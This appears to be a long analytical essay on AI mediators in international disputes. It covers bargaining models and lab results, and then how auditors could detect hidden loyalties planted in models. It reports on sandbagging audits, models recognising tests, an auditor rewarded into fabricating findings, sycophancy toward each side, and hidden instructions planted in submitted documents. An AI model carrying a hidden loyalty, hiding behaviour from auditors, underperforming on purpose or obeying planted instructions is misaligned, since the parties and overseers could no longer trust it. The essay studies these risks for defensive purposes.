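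A mediator who cares only about preventing war will report the higher danger in both cases, because only that report can produce a concession. The state knows this and ignores the warning even when it is true, so the risk of war stays at 30 percent.

A mediator who also wants the state to keep its territory would tell it when the danger was low. The state can therefore believe the same mediator when the danger is high, and the overall risk of war falls to 5 percent. This works only if the mediator's sympathy is neither too weak nor too strong. If the mediator fears war as much as the state does but values the territory less than a sixth as much, it will still exaggerate the danger. If it values the territory more than two and a half times as much, it will urge the state to gamble when the state should give way. Kydd's full model also has upper and lower limits on the mediator's sympathy.

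Believable advice can also make war more likely. If the concession in the example left the state with 5 instead of 3, the state would concede without any advice. A trusted mediator who reported a low danger would persuade it to stand firm, raising the risk of war from zero to 5 percent. Kydd thinks mediators rarely enter such disputes, because a state ready to concede so much has little need of one.

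An AI mediator trained only to prevent war, and free to choose what to tell each side, would have the peacemaker's problem. An AI adviser that openly worked for one government would be more believable to that government, provided it had evidence about the rival that the government lacked. Neutrality does less harm when neither side is hiding anything. Kydd suggests, for example, that an impartial expert could be believable about the likely effects of an agreement. AI may be good at predicting such effects, such as how a dam would change a river's flow.

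### Haig and Chernomyrdin

Kydd illustrates the argument with two wars. In April 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, which sent a fleet to retake them. The American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, tried to mediate. He sympathised with Britain but believed a mediator had to be neutral. He repeatedly warned Argentina's military rulers that the British would fight. When his emissary delivered the warning one last time, President Galtieri answered, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig would have had reason to give it even if it had been false, because the United States wanted Argentina to withdraw.

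In 1999 Serbian forces were driving ethnic Albanians out of Kosovo, and NATO was bombing Serbia to stop them. President Clinton had publicly ruled out a ground invasion. In June the Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, persuaded Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to accept terms only slightly better than those he had refused before the bombing. Kydd quotes a Russian source as saying that the Russians told Milosevic to take the threat of a ground attack seriously. Russia was on Serbia's side, so Milosevic had little reason to suspect a bluff.

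The cases illustrate the model, but two cases can't do much to confirm it, and other explanations fit both. Milosevic had endured weeks of bombing by then, and Chernomyrdin's message may have mattered mainly because it implied that Russia would not rescue him. Domestic politics might have made it impossible for Galtieri to retreat, whatever he believed about the British.

The Kosovo case helps explain why a state might accept a mediator who favours its opponent. NATO wanted Milosevic to believe it would fight on, and a friend of Serbia could tell him so more convincingly than NATO. A state with weaker resolve has more to fear from such a mediator. Kydd argues that it will still accept one if governments generally take refusal as a sign that a state has something to hide.

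Mediators who meet Kydd's conditions are probably rare, because the people who know most about one side tend to be close to it. Haig's long dealings with British officials helped him judge British resolve, but also gave Argentina a reason to discount his judgement. In *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution*, Salamanca also objects that Kydd's model takes the mediator's evidence as given, regardless of who supplied it, whereas the British government itself probably convinced Haig of its resolve.

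### What the statistics show about bias

Statistical evidence gives Kydd's argument some support. Kydd cites a 1999 study by Christopher Gelpi of international crises between 1918 and 1988, which found that the state challenging the status quo did worse when the mediator was its own ally. One would expect this if allies can talk a state into moderation. But an ally can also threaten to withdraw its help, which would have the same effect without changing anyone's beliefs.

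Salamanca reports that a 2007 study of civil wars by Isak Svensson found that mediators biased towards the government were effective, while those biased towards the rebels had no significant effect. In Salamanca's own model, the rebels know their strength and the government decides what to offer. If the conflict of interest is severe, a mediator who favours the rebels protects them by passing on nothing useful.

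Other theorists reach different conclusions. According to Salamanca, Rauchhaus found in 2006 that impartial mediators do better than biased ones, and Smith and Stam found in 2003 that biased mediators are ineffective. Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of bias. For Kydd, a biased mediator shares one side's preferences about the outcome, while for Rauchhaus, a biased mediator wants an outcome outside the range between the two sides' ideal settlements. Nobody has shown that bias reliably helps, but mediators clearly don't have to be impartial to succeed.

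### A procedure that makes honesty pay

In these arguments, the mediator decides what to say case by case. Salamanca points out that a mediator committed to a plan the parties know in advance doesn't have Kydd's problem, because its own wishes no longer affect what it says. Committed here means able to stick to the plan even when departing from it looks better at the time.

In *Mediation and Peace* (2015), Hörner, Morelli and Squintani worked out how much a mediator could achieve with no evidence of its own, no money and no power to enforce anything. In one example, two states dispute a prize worth 1. Each is strong or weak with equal probability and knows only its own strength. War shrinks the prize to 0.7. A strong state that fights a weak one gets all 0.7, while two states of equal strength get 0.35 each.

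Proposing an even split every time would not work. A strong state that knows nothing about its rival expects 0.525 from war, the average of 0.7 and 0.35, so it would turn down 0.5.

The best mediator asks each side privately whether it is strong or weak. If both say weak, it proposes an even split. If one says strong and the other weak, it proposes a 70/30 split in favour of the strong side 62.5 percent of the time and an even split otherwise. If both say strong, it proposes an even split half the time and otherwise quits, which leads to war. If both sides are honest and accept the proposals, war happens only when the mediator quits. Both sides are strong a quarter of the time, and the mediator quits in half of those cases, so peace follows 87.5 percent of the time.

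The plan works only if a weak state has no reason to claim to be strong. If it is honest, it receives 0.5 against a weak rival and an average of 0.375 against a strong one, or 0.4375 overall. If it lies, it averages 0.625 against a weak rival and 0.25 against a strong one, where it gets 0.5 half the time and nothing when the mediator quits. Lying also brings 0.4375 overall, so the state gains nothing by it.

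A strong state must also be willing to accept an even split. When the mediator proposes one, the state can infer that its rival is weak with probability 3/7 and strong with probability 4/7. Its expected payoff from war is then 3/7 × 0.7 + 4/7 × 0.35 = 0.5, the same as the split, so it has no reason to refuse.

Confidentiality is essential here because a strong state that knew its rival was weak would fight rather than accept less than a 70 percent share. If every proposal revealed the rival's strength, the mediator would have to offer 70/30 whenever a strong side faced a weak one. Weak states would then be more tempted to pretend to be strong, and the mediator would have to punish this by quitting in 80 percent of cases where both sides claimed strength. Overall, peace would follow only 80 percent of the time.

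In this model, a mediator can do as well as an arbitrator. The arbitrator would impose a split that gives a strong state 62.5 percent and a weak state 37.5 percent. The strong state would refuse that split if a mediator proposed it, but the mediator can give it the same share on average by sometimes proposing 70 percent and sometimes 50.

### What the parties have to trust

The states need to trust several things about the mediator, but these do not include its judgement of their strength, its sources or its affection for either of them.

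| What the parties must trust | What happens otherwise in the example |
|---|---|
| The mediator keeps each report secret | If strong states learn when a rival is weak, they refuse the even split, and peace falls to about 69 percent even if everyone stays honest |
| It uses the announced odds | If it proposes an even split to unequal sides half the time, war is worth 0.525 to a strong state, which refuses |
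| It quits when the plan requires | If it never quits, a weak state can expect 0.56 from lying and 0.44 from honesty |
| It treats both sides alike | If it always proposes 70/30 when its favourite is the stronger, a weak rival's average share falls from 0.375 to 0.30 |
| The rival reports honestly | If strong states expect lies, war becomes slightly better for them than an even split |

A party would find most of these failures hard to notice, because it sees one proposal, and a 70/30 proposal looks the same whether it came from a fair draw or from a mediator who favours the other side. Even a mediator who never quits would take a long time to detect. An honest mediator quits in an eighth of cases, so an observer would need to see 23 negotiations in a row without the mediator quitting to be 95 percent confident that something was wrong.

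The odds also depend on facts that real governments dispute. If each state thought its rival had a 60 percent chance of being weak, a strong state would refuse the even split that it accepts at 50 percent. No foreign ministry could estimate that chance with much confidence.

### A computer mediator in the laboratory

*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested the plan on 144 people, mostly undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College. Each pair of participants divided 100 points under the rules above. Participants were anonymous to each other, changed partners every round and earned an average of $28. Each participant's chance of being strong in a given round was one-half in six of the 12 sessions and one-third in the other six.

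Every group tried several arrangements. In direct talks, the two players sent each other a message about their strength and then made demands. With the computer mediator, they sent the message privately to a program. The program followed the best plan, which everyone could see on a screen throughout. With a human mediator, another participant received the messages and decided what to propose, without having announced a plan. This participant earned 60 points for a deal, 40 for quitting and 20 if a player rejected the proposal.

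| | Direct talks | Human mediator | Computer mediator | Best possible in theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak players who admitted it, one-half chance of strength | 31% | 38% | 57% | 100% |
| Peace, one-half chance | 57% | 50% | 55% | 87.5% |
| Weak players who admitted it, one-third chance | 30% | 49% | 64% | 100% |
| Peace, one-third chance | 49% | 40% | 46% | 78% |

Weak players were much more honest with the computer than with each other, as the theory predicts. But peace was no more common with the computer than in direct talks, and it was less common with a human mediator.

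The plan failed partly because it left no margin for error. If everyone is honest, a strong player is indifferent between an even split and war. If one weak player in ten lies, war becomes worth about 0.503 to the strong player, so refusing the split is the better choice. Honest strong players refused more than a third of the even splits they received. Lies by weak players also made the computer quit more often, because it received two claims of strength more often.

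The participants were not simply confused. Casella and colleagues calculated how much each player lost by not choosing the best response to how others played. When players had a one-half chance of being strong, 93 percent of them lost less than 5 percent when they were strong, as did 64 percent when they were weak. Players lost very little from small mistakes, but those mistakes led to many more wars.

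When each player has a one-third chance of being strong, the best mediation plan hides no information, and an honest strong player never receives an even split. Peace was still much less common than the theory predicts. Many strong players claimed to be weak and then rejected the proposal, which didn't lower their expected payoff because they could expect the same from fighting. Casella and colleagues suggest that these players may have preferred to start the conflict themselves rather than leave it to the computer.

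The human mediators are a poor guide to professional ones. They were untrained and had no reputation to protect. When both players claimed strength and the chance of strength was one-half, they quit in only 36 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for the computer. The players also knew the computer's plan but not the person's, so they may have been more honest with the computer because they knew its plan, not because it wasn't human.

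A better plan would probably accept a lower predicted chance of peace in return for a margin of safety, as Casella and colleagues propose. In the example, the mediator could offer an even split to unequal sides 20 percent of the time and to two strong sides 32 percent of the time. Honesty would then be strictly better than lying, accepting would be strictly better than refusing, and peace would follow in 83 percent of cases. If one weak state in five lied, strong states should still accept, and peace would follow about 75 percent of the time. Under the original plan, strong states should refuse every even split once they expect that much lying, and peace would follow only about 50 percent of the time. A supplier could revise a program in this way and test it again, but it is much harder to do the same with an experienced envoy's habits.

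### Secrets that a go-between cannot draw out

The gain from a fixed procedure also depends on what the two sides are hiding. In *Mediation and Peace*, they hide their strength, which affects what both would get from a war. In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) studied states that hide their own costs of fighting or their resolve. They proved that a go-between who learns only what these states choose to say can achieve no more than the states could by talking directly.

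Their example resembles Kydd's. Suppose one state would win a war with probability 0.4, and war would cost it 0.1 of the prize's value. Its rival's cost is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. The state can demand half the prize, which the rival will accept at either cost, or 0.9 of it, which the rival will accept only if its cost is high. The larger demand gives the state 0.6 on average, so it makes that demand and runs a 50 percent risk of war.

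A mediator can't help by asking the rival what its cost is, because a rival with a high cost would claim a low one to keep 0.5 of the prize instead of 0.1. If the mediator couldn't credibly pass the answer on, the rival could safely tell the truth, but its answer wouldn't affect the outcome. Fey and Ramsay show that this holds whatever the mediator's preferences, however many rounds the talks have, and whether the messages are public or private, as long as each side remains free to choose war.

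Hörner and colleagues explain that the results differ because the secrets differ. A strong state accepts an even split when it might be facing another strong state, so hiding the rival's strength can change its decision. The rival's costs don't affect what the state would get from a war, so hiding them can't make it accept less. A mediator that only collects reports could therefore help when the secret is how many missiles work, but not when it is how many casualties a government would tolerate.

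Fey and Ramsay conclude that a mediator in the second kind of dispute needs information of its own. Their example is Robert Gates, an American official who went to India and Pakistan during their 1990 crisis. Gates shared American intelligence and war game results with both governments and argued that neither would gain from a war.

A 2008 study by Burcu Savun measured mediators' access to information through their diplomatic posts, trade and alliances with the parties. The predicted chance of success was 1.4 percent for mediators with no such access and 39.7 percent for those with a lot. *Third Party Knowledge and Success in Civil War Mediation* (2020) likewise found that diplomatic knowledge of the parties mattered in peace agreements between 1989 and 2005. However, a country with embassies, trade and alliances can also put pressure on the parties, so Savun's result may partly reflect that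 power.

An AI mediator trained largely on public text would start with a disadvantage, because it would have little information about a government's resolve that the rival's own analysts could not find. Satellite images could help it count tanks but can't show whether a cabinet would use them. Secret intelligence from its supplier's government would make it better informed, but the parties would then have to trust that government too.

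A mediator may help a party to understand its own position. In *Shuttle Diplomacy*, Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024) model a mediator who moves back and forth between the parties and helps each gradually discover what a settlement is worth to it. In their model, this procedure always allows an efficient settlement, which a single round of mediation cannot guarantee. An AI system could take a delegation through the consequences of each proposal, but the delegation would have to trust the system not to slant the content or order of the information it presented.

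### How future work binds a human mediator

A human mediator can't publish a program that controls their behaviour, but one who expects more work has a reason to keep secrets and to walk out when they said they would, because parties that stop believing them will go elsewhere. Suppose a mediator would gain 2 today by breaking a promise, but would lose ten future assignments worth 1 each if exposed. The mediator gains more by keeping the promise if the chance of exposure is above 20 percent. An envoy on a last assignment before retirement has no future work to lose, though pride or principle may still lead them to keep their promises.

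Some evidence suggests that mediators do quit. Hörner and colleagues examined 134 attempts to settle disputes between states. They counted a mediator as having quit if an attempt failed and the mediator began no new one between the same two states for ten years. By that measure, mediators quit after 38 of 91 failures, or about 42 percent. Mediators who had quit at least once handled 116 of the 134 attempts, which might mean that parties value a willingness to leave. It might also just mean that busy mediators, such as the United Nations, have had more chances to quit. Some of those counted as quitting may have lost interest or lost the parties' consent.

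Kofi Annan's mediation in Kenya is a clearer example. After a disputed election in December 2007 led to widespread killing, the African Union asked Annan, a former United Nations secretary-general, to lead the talks. Annan insisted that other governments support a single process, so that the two leaders could not turn to another mediator, and he warned the leaders that he would not stay forever. When they stalled, he suspended the talks, and they then negotiated with more urgency. The United Nations and the Arab League later chose Annan as their envoy to Syria, partly because of this success. Outside powers supported opposing sides there, and Annan resigned as the violence grew.

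Reputation is less effective at deterring lies. Kydd points out that if a mediator warns of war and the state backs down, nobody finds out whether the rival would have fought. The mediator's record then includes a peaceful settlement whether or not the warning was true. The prospect of future work can also encourage the wrong behaviour, because a mediator whom governments hire for a high rate of agreements has a reason to keep talks going when the plan is to quit. Hörner and colleagues argue that mediators who can't commit to quitting may do no better than direct talks.

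### What could bind an AI mediator

A published program like the one in the laboratory is the closest substitute for a mediator's promise. It has no career to protect and no reason to prolong a failing negotiation. Remote attestation could show each party that the agreed program had run. The parties could then inspect what the commitment rests on, whereas a human mediator can offer only a past record.

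The laboratory program, however, was much simpler than a language model. It received a one-word report from each side and chose among a few outcomes. If a language model had to read 50 pages and decide whether they amounted to a claim of strength, the parties would have to trust its reading, which they could not predict even if they had the model's weights. A safer arrangement would be for each government to send its one-word report straight to a short program, and for the language model to then draft the settlement the program selected.

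A mediator's threat to quit is also weaker when the parties can start another copy of it a minute later. Two strong states would both want to restart, because an even split gives each 0.5 and war only 0.35. But if everyone expects one restart, a weak state gains by lying, because it can expect 0.5 instead of the 0.4375 it would get by being honest. The rivals would have to promise not to restart the talks, and they would be most tempted to break that promise after the mediator quits. Annan had a similar problem with rival mediators, but there were only a few of them and he could ask their governments to stand aside.

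A supplier's reputation could take the place of an envoy's. The supplier has far more business to lose than an envoy, and proof that one copy of its model had cheated would damage the whole product. But most customers buy AI for work such as programming and may not care what happened in a peace negotiation. They may also have few alternatives, or may stay after a scandal, as some of Crypto AG's customers did. A supplier's own government might also force it to cheat, even if it would lose customers. Suppliers also replace their models often, so a good record may belong to a model that is no longer in use.

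Legal liability would let an injured party claim compensation, or the supplier could leave a deposit with a neutral bank and forfeit it for a breach. Neither would make up for a lost war. Liability would also need a court that both rivals accept. If leaks rarely came to light, the deposit would have to be worth far more than the secrets it protected.

Penalties are easier to apply to some breaches than others. A signed record could prove that the supplier ran the wrong program or repeated a random draw until it got the result it wanted. It would be much harder to prove that a summary made one side's offer sound slightly less serious than it was.

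## Whether a hidden loyalty in the system could be found

When an AI mediator's summary makes one side's offer sound less serious, the cause may be a mistake or a hidden loyalty, which is a disposition to favour one party while appearing neutral. Someone may have planted the loyalty in the model, or the model may have acquired it by accident during training. Governments can't rule out hidden loyalties in people either, so a party choosing between a human and an AI needs to know how likely it would be to detect one in each.

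### How governments check people

Governments mostly vet their own officials with background checks. Investigators review a candidate's finances, foreign contacts and past jobs, and interview people who know the candidate. Some agencies add a polygraph, a machine that records breathing, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions.

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985, including the names of Soviet officials who were secretly working for the United States. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. He bought a $540,000 house in cash on a government salary. Investigators made their case partly by noticing that he tended to deposit money soon after meeting a Soviet diplomat. The FBI arrested him in 1994, nine years after he began selling secrets.

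In the standard review of the polygraph, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council judged the evidence for the test's accuracy "scanty and scientifically weak". Across 52 sets of laboratory data, it found a median accuracy index of 0.86, which means that, given one liar and one honest person, the test rates the liar as more suspicious 86 percent of the time.

That is well above chance, but not good enough for screening large numbers of people. Suppose 10 of 10,000 officials are spies. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a polygraph with that index, set to catch 8 of the spies, would also flag about 2,500 honest officials. The test works better for investigating a particular event, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003), which advises the US Congress. The Energy Department, which had commissioned the review, kept screening its staff with polygraphs.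 Stephen Fienberg, who chaired the review committee, warned that overconfidence in the test could lead agencies to neglect other checks, CBS News reported.

The National Research Council's review also found no sign that any agency had clear, stable criteria for judging answers to security screening questions, a finding that applies to any search for disloyalty. For example, an official who once had lunch with a foreign diplomat may not know whether the honest answer to a question about "unauthorised contact" is yes or no.

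Rivals get hardly any of this evidence about a mediator. Pakistan's government can vet Pakistani negotiators, but Tehran can't read their bank statements or give them a polygraph. It knows which country they work for, what they have done before and how they behave in the talks. Tehran can learn a lot from this about their open allegiances but little about hidden ones, so an AI mediator could be easier to check for hidden loyalties without meeting a very high standard.

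### Three places to look in a model

An auditor, meaning anyone who examines a model for hidden aims, can study its training records, its behaviour in tests and its internal activity while it runs.

Training records include the texts the model learned from and the scores used to reward some answers over others. They are the closest equivalent to Ames's bank statements, since a planted loyalty has to come from training. But nobody can read them all, and an auditor who searches them by computer has to guess what to search for.

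Tests of behaviour are easier to run because they need only the ability to send the model questions. They can catch an obvious loyalty quickly. In July 2025, people noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's stated views before answering politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI said that this behaviour was unintended and resulted from the model having information about who had made it.

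A model may behave differently if it can tell a test from real work. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that was used to look inside the company's own models for signs that they suspected a test. In one safety test, which gave a model the chance to destroy files while writing code, the tool found such signs in 16 percent of cases, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. In ordinary use by customers, the figure was below 1 percent. A test that uses an invented dispute between two invented countries might well raise the same suspicion.

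The third place to look is the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads and writes. They could in principle expose a loyalty the model never mentions, and they are becoming more important as evidence. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. An auditor who reads only what such a model writes will miss more of how it reached its answer.

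In some ways a model is harder to investigate than a spy. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames had to meet the people who paid him, and he spent their money. A model needs no contact with its beneficiary after training, so it leaves no such trail. But auditors can question copies of it and examine their activations as often as they like.

### What blind audits have found

Researchers measure how well these methods work with blind audits, in which one team plants a hidden aim in a model and another, not told what it is, tries to find it. In an early example, published by Samuel Marks and colleagues in 2025, the model secretly tried to please the automated grader used in its training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered this. The fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

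Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess when asked. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI agent running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. At the end of each attempt, it made ten guesses at the behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

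An agent that could only chat with the model succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best tool, which gave the model many varied text fragments to continue, raised this to 58 percent. Tools that read the model's activations helped with some models but never matched the best tool that worked without them. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded 51 percent of the time with the easiest group of models and 22 percent with the hardest, where no tool improved on plain chat by more than about 2 percentage points.

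One of the other behaviours resembles what a rival would fear in a mediator. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked for Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. An agent that could only chat with the model rarely noticed this. An agent with a tool that made the model write the kind of message it expected from a user found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, because many of the users the model imagined were from Anthropic. Auditors of an AI mediator would already know which two governments to ask about, which should make such a loyalty easier to find.

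Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, so the results don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a model without one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, did include harmless models, though it tested for hidden abilities rather than hidden loyalties. One team prepared five models, two that deliberately did badly on certain tests and three harmless decoys with odd habits. After 160 hours, the team searching for the underperforming models had classified one of the five correctly, missing one of the two underperformers and wrongly flagging all three decoys. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two correctly. Coin tosses would typically get two or three right.

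A rival would worry about false accusations almost as much as missed loyalties, since a false accusation could wreck talks that an honest system was handling well. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an AI auditor for alarming findings, and it learned to fabricate them. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations and added innocent models. The resulting auditor, based on the same small model as the one in AuditBench, matched the larger Claude Opus 4.6 and made very few false accusations.

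Taylor and colleagues found it easier to fix the models that were deliberately underperforming than to identify them. Retraining on a single correct answer from the test restored both models' full performance. The researchers caution that models built to underperform for an experiment may be easier to fix than models that developed the behavior themselves. Using this method to remove a hidden loyalty would also require an example of a correct, neutral proposal, and the rival parties might not agree on one.

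Auditors can also search for a hidden loyalty with the Anthropic tool that detected suspicion of tests. One copy of a model learns to describe a list of activations in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The more accurately the second copy rebuilds them, the more information the description must contain. When auditors had no training records, those with this tool identified the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for those with other tools. The descriptions can be wrong, and sometimes mention details that were not in the text the model read, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and checks them by other methods.

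The full paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), adds that earlier successes on this task depended crucially on access to the training data. But auditors with only the records from the first stage of training did better than auditors with all the records, who spent most of their time searching the wrong part of them.

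Researchers deliberately planted the aims in all these experiments. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that even a planted loyalty can escape outside testing and screening of the training data. There is less evidence about accidental loyalties, such as a slant picked up from one country's newspapers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether tools that help in these games also help with behaviour that arises naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that natural cases are harder, because a brief extra round of training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, while a slant absorbed from millions of articles may be spread throughout it.

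### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose a party thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a mediator has a hidden loyalty. If an audit finds a fraction s of such loyalties and never accuses a neutral model, the chance that one remains after a clean result is:

0.1 × (1 − s) / (0.1 × (1 − s) + 0.9)

The table applies this to the success rates above. The last row also allows for the honest people whom a polygraph would flag.

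| Check | Share found | Chance of a hidden loyalty after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Activations described in words, no training records | 12–15% | About 9% |
| AuditBench, hardest models, average of all tools | 22% | 8% |
| AuditBench, chat only | 36% | 7% |
| AuditBench, best tool | 58% | 4.5% |
| Polygraph at its laboratory accuracy, set to catch 80% | 80% | 3% |

The polygraph does best, but it had an easier test. Its laboratory subjects were mostly volunteers lying about staged offences, while the models in AuditBench had been trained not to confess. Real spies have more reason to prepare than volunteers do. The figures for AI may also be too low for late 2026, because a government could use a much stronger auditor than Claude Haiku 4.5 and give it weeks instead of a single short session. However, the agent's task was made easier by having ten guesses and knowing there was something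 to find.

Whether these improvements matter depends on the party's trust threshold. A party that fears only hidden loyalty and has a threshold of 0.9 was undecided before the audit, so a clean result from even a weak audit is a reason to go ahead. With a threshold of 0.99, it would need an audit that finds about 91 percent of loyalties, and none in the table comes close. Two audits that each found 58 percent would together find 82 percent if their failures were unrelated. That is optimistic, since a loyalty that one team misses is probably harder than average for the next team to find.

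### Reading single neurons

An auditor who understood how a model worked would not have to guess what to ask it. Much of a language model consists of neurons, small units that each combine many numbers into one and pass it on. Researchers long believed that a typical neuron mixed unrelated concepts. The best-known example is a neuron in an image-classifying model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

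Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argues in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a misreading. He treats a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and estimates that, in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of these halves have one main job and about 7 percent have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. He calls the argument a working hypothesis and says the exact figures depend on what counts as one job.

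Others have reached compatible results. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations about as compactly as the artificial units researchers had built to replace them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Each fact is spread across many neurons, but those neurons generally represent something related to it.

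In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of models before and after extra training and used the differences to find behaviours that the training had instilled. This method could help an outside auditor, but only if the supplier also handed over the earlier version of the model.

A model could be biased even if an auditor could read every one of its neurons. An AI mediator needs neurons for Iran, the United States, threats and concessions, so an auditor would expect to find them all. The bias might lie in how strongly a mention of Iran activates the idea of a threat. To find it, the auditor would have to study how neurons work together. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, which form more than a trillion pairs, and most of the model's decisions involve many more than two neurons.

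An auditor might find that the system strongly associates one country with threats, but that country may really have made more of them. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* raises a similar problem, that it may be hard to distinguish loyalty to someone from ordinary knowledge about them. The auditor needs a standard for how a neutral mediator would treat the two countries. Without one, the auditor would be much like a polygraph examiner with no agreed criteria for judging an answer.

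Larger models are harder to interpret. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons a model needs for each word or part of a word to keep its predictions almost unchanged. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that outsiders cannot know whether the findings apply to the leading companies' private models, but expects that at least some do.

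Certifying that a model is neutral would require a nearly complete account of how it reaches its decisions. Producing such an account was the long-term aim of Anthropic's interpretability team, but Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has moved towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. In talks that governments might hold in the next few years, interpretability is more likely to give auditors leads to investigate than proof that a model has no hidden loyalty.

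### What the supplier would have to open

The most informative audits need the most access. To search as thoroughly as the successful teams did, a rival would want the weights, the training records and probably earlier versions of the model. Suppliers have strong reasons to refuse, because anyone who copies the weights has the product, and training records can reveal a company's methods to competitors and may contain customers' data. The supplier's government might also forbid the transfer.

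A neutral state could host the audit on its own machines, with both rivals' experts in the room and the supplier's staff watching what left the room. Google's double-blind test of Gemini shows that part of this is possible, but everyone involved in that test approved the code before it ran. A search for an unknown loyalty depends on following up surprises, so the supplier would have to let suspicious foreign experts run tests it had not approved.

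Using a model with public weights would avoid some of these difficulties, since each government could study it at home for as long as it liked. But most such models come without their full training records, and when a supplier does provide them, the parties need to know that they are complete. The supplier could help by logging the data during training in a form that nobody could alter afterwards, but it would have to start before anyone thought of using the model for diplomacy.

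The auditors' tools need checking too. The agents in these experiments all ran on Anthropic's models, and Beijing would be very unlikely to accept a Claude model's audit of Claude. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* advises governments to get their evaluation tools from a different source than the systems they evaluate.

A neutral state could also keep a sealed copy of the weights after the talks, so that auditors could re-examine it with better tools. This might deter some suppliers, since a loyalty planted in 2027 could still be found in 2035. It might also shorten the wait for proof, which lasted almost fifty years for Crypto AG's customers. But the losing side would still have lived with the settlement for years before the loyalty was found.

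### A contest between rival teams

The two governments could test their auditors by taking turns to plant loyalties in copies of the model they proposed to use and search for them. One side's team would hand over a mixture of altered and untouched copies. The other side's team would have to pick out the altered ones and name the country each favoured, with the same access it would have before real talks. The tasks should involve drafting and summarising proposals, because a bias that never changes the terms would matter little to either side.

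The contest would need 61 models, slightly more than AuditBench has, of which 32 would have planted loyalties and 29 would be untouched copies. A team that found all 32 loyalties could be 95 percent confident that it catches more than 91 percent of loyalties like those, the rate that the party with a threshold of 0.99 required. If it also accused none of the 29 untouched copies, it could be equally confident that it wrongly accuses fewer than one in ten. At 48 hours of work per model, the amount the British experiment allowed, ten people could examine all 61 in under two months.

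A state that meant to plant a loyalty in the real mediator would have good reason to keep its best techniques out of the contest, which would make the auditors look better than they were. The organisers could invite teams from other countries and pay them for every planted loyalty the auditors missed. They would also need to control what the contest taught people. A commenter on *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* objected that such research could help attackers as well as defenders, and one of the paper's authors suggested releasing the altered models and the results but not the methods used to alter the models.

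The contest could not measure how well auditors detect accidental slants, because no team would have planted them and nobody would know the right answer. Its results would also apply mainly to the model the teams had used. Auditors did more than twice as well on AuditBench's easiest models as on its hardest, though nearly all of that difference came from how the models were trained. The governments would therefore have to hold at least a smaller contest each time the supplier replaced the model.

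## Whether one side could steer the system, or the system steer both

Steering means influencing a mediator's output, or a party's choices through the mediator, without the affected side noticing. It can happen in two ways, which call for different precautions. A party can steer the mediator during the talks, so even a mediator with no hidden loyalty can end up helping one side. The mediator can also steer the parties, perhaps towards terms its supplier would like or just towards signing something.

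### When a party steers the mediator

A party can misstate what it would settle for, which can work on any mediator, human or AI. It can also slant its account of the dispute or hide instructions to the mediator in a document it submits. How well these two methods work depends on how easily the model is swayed.

Language models tend to side with whoever is talking to them. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ELEPHANT*, described moral conflicts to 11 models from each side in turn. In 48 percent of cases, the models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they were not in the wrong. An AI mediator that meets each government privately also hears one account at a time. If it told each government that its position on the river was right, both would leave less willing to compromise. An audit for loyalty to one country could easily miss this fault, because the mediator would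 favour whichever side was speaking.

Hidden instructions are a cruder method. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research papers from 14 institutions contained concealed text instructing AI reviewers to praise them. A ministry could hide similar instructions for an AI mediator in the annex to a 400-page submission.

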